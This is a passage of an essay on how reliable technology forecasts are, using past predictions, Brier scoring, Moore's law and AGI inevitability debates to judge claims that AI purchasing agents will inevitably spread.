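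Sonic booms, high fuel consumption and airport noise ruined the business case for supersonic airliners. Governments chose to ban supersonic flights over land, but the booms and fuel consumption were a matter of physics. Supersonic airliners are therefore a poor example of a society turning down an overwhelming advantage. Officials, manufacturers and airlines all believed in an advantage that turned out not to exist. The argument that someone else would build the aircraft anyway was correct, but the countries that built it lost a great deal of money.

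### When the sceptics were wrong

A list of failed predictions would be misleading without the cases where doubters did worse. In February 1995, the astronomer Clifford Stoll argued in *Newsweek* that online shopping would not replace shops, partly because the internet lacked salespeople and a trustworthy way to send money. Amazon opened to the public that July, and by 2024 Americans did about 16% of their retail spending online.

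Stoll described the internet of 1995 fairly accurately, but companies had a reason to fix its faults. Someone who dismisses purchasing agents because they can't yet prove whom they represent could likewise overlook the incentive to fix that problem. Yet almost thirty years later, about 84% of retail spending still took place offline. A forecaster who had called online shopping inevitable would look right if that meant a huge new industry, but not if it meant the end of shops.

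Sceptics can also be wrong, even when they fit curves carefully. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the work of Theodore Modis, who argues that growth under competition slows and levels off in an S-shaped curve. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet.

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions, were the furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd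 estimates that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was unusually optimistic, expected AI to score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, but models had reached 94% by September.

This counts against the view that interested parties always exaggerate, since company leaders came closer than neutral forecasters with good records. It is also a reason not to assume that agents will stay as unreliable as they are now. But benchmark scores and developers' revenue measure the technology and its sales, while the dispute over inevitability is mostly about its effects, which Wise found harder to predict. In the McKinsey survey, by contrast, people overestimated one such effect. Far more of them expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce than reported a year later that it had.

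### A claim that could lose

Many of these disputes arise because nobody agreed in advance what would count as success. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet fulfilled this forecast in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. He contrasts it with a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, which anyone can check.

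A testable claim about AI agents needs a date, a threshold and a policy condition. For example:

1. By the end of 2030,
2. large American companies will make at least half of their supplier payments above $5,000 through AI agents, without a person approving each payment,
3. even in states that required such approval in 2027.

The date matters because almost anything possible becomes likely if people wait long enough. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for the chance that an event happens at least once in T years, if its chance is f in each year and the years are independent:

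P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If there is a 5% chance each year that a state abandons its approval rule, the chance that it does so is 40% within ten years and 92% within fifty. If better enforcement cuts the annual chance to 1%, the fifty-year chance falls to 39%. Two forecasters using these different annual rates could both say that the rule will probably be abandoned eventually, but they would disagree about whether that is likely within fifty years.

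Some believers in rapid progress have given dates, which lets others check their predictions. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams extended what he saw as a law of acceleration and concluded that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini recount. He was wrong. In 1983 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made a claim that was harder to disprove, writing that a technological "singularity" was certain even though nobody could predict how it would come about.

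The policy condition separates an inevitable outcome from one that is merely likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks companies have a 95% chance of reaching the payment threshold if no law requires approval, but only a 25% chance if one does. She also thinks there is a 90% chance that no such law will pass. Her overall forecast is

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 25% = 88%

The forecaster who says 88% also believes that a law would cut the chance by 70 percentage points, so her forecast doesn't imply that resistance is pointless. She would be claiming inevitability only if her forecasts with and without the law were both close to 100%. Researchers could score both forecasts if some states passed the law and others didn't, although the states that passed it might differ from the others in other ways.

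Once the results are in, a Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone calls ten outcomes inevitable, gives each a 99% chance, and five of them happen. The five that happen add 0.0001 each to the total and the five that don't add 0.9801 each, so the average score is about 0.49. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25.

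A forecaster who always says 99% beats one who always says 50% only if at least three-quarters of her claims come true. None of the general collections of long-range technology forecasts described above reached that level. If Kahn and Wiener had given each of their 100 innovations a 90% chance, they would have scored about 0.45. They would have done better on computers and communication, where 80% came true, with a score of about 0.17.

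The Brier score, on which lower is better, discourages exaggeration. A forecaster who thinks an outcome has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.29 if she says 99%. In practice, people rarely face such a penalty. Muehlhauser found that even the best-known long-range forecasting studies apparently had no plan to check their results. A speaker who calls agents inevitable may win attention, customers or investment today and lose nothing if the prediction fails in 2035.

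### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can help cause what it predicts, but scoring treats it only as a description of the future. Moore's law is the best-known example in technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps setting out how small chip features should be by particular dates.

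The roadmaps helped because no company could make a new generation of chips alone. A chipmaker needed new lenses, chemicals and measuring equipment from different suppliers at about the same time. A supplier had nobody to sell to if it finished two years early and lost its customers if it finished two years late. Because each company expected the others to meet the roadmap's date, each had a good reason to meet it too.

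Moore's law held partly because companies kept paying for more research. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Agents could benefit from similar coordination. If card networks, retailers and software companies all expect agents to handle most purchases by 2029, they will build systems that make this easier.

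Shared belief can't make every forecast come true. Governments, manufacturers and airlines all prepared for supersonic travel, and it still failed. A target works best when the technology is feasible and the main obstacle is that nobody wants to move first.

Belief in a race can have a similar effect even when the forecast is badly wrong. In 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union could deploy up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but by then it had four. Yusuf writes that inflated estimates of Soviet forces gave American officials a reason to build far more weapons than they needed to deter an attack. The same estimates also strengthened the case for arms control.

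Fisher and Severini see this danger in beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across many kinds of task. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider the change certain, and weak ones consider it likely. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the coming future as "unstoppable". Fisher and Severini argue that companies and governments that believe AGI is inevitable will feel enormous pressure to develop it first. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

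In the earlier game between two firms, a small change in belief can reverse a firm's decision. In the version where deploying agents alone pays 9, holding back is the better choice as long as the chance that the rival deploys is below 25%. A manager who puts that chance at 20% can expect to earn 8.8 by holding back and 8.6 by deploying. If a confident speech at a trade conference raises her estimate to 30%, she can expect 8.2 by holding back and 8.4 by deploying, so she deploys. Her rival heard the same speech and deploys too. The speaker may later cite both decisions as proof that the speech was right.

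Expert surveys can strengthen such beliefs without adding much independent evidence. Fisher and Severini examine the surveys behind *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential book on the risks of advanced AI. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run, and only 31% of the people invited to the more recent poll replied. People who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to attend and to answer. The results could still be right, but they support a forecast less strongly than answers from a random sample of researchers would.

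*Making AI Inevitable* analyzes arguments and doesn't measure how much belief speeds up development. Believing that AI will be transformative also doesn't force a developer to race unless the developer believes that being first brings a lasting advantage and that rivals won't agree to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its most important training in 2026 while expecting AI to transform the world, and officials who thought nuclear weapons would spread negotiated a treaty to prevent that.

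Claims of inevitability could also affect voters, though it is hard to guess in which direction. In 2012 the psychologists Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons told people about a planned reduction in city speed limits. People who learned that the change was certain viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, while people who learned that it might still fail viewed it less favourably. If people respond to AI in the same way, calling agents inevitable would soften opposition to them, and calling them likely would harden it. But the finding may not carry over to agents, because people who expect them to arrive may want stricter rules to be ready in time.

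An experiment could test this. Researchers would give everyone the same description of purchasing agents, and also tell a randomly chosen group that the agents are certain to spread whatever governments do. They would then ask everyone whether the law should require a person to approve large payments. To reliably detect a fall in support from 60% to 55%, they would need about 1,500 people in each group. They should also ask whether such a law could work, because people who still dislike agents might stop supporting a rule they think is bound to fail. A third group should read that agents will probably spread but that governments could still prevent it, since in the speed-limit study a remaining chance of escape turned people against the change.
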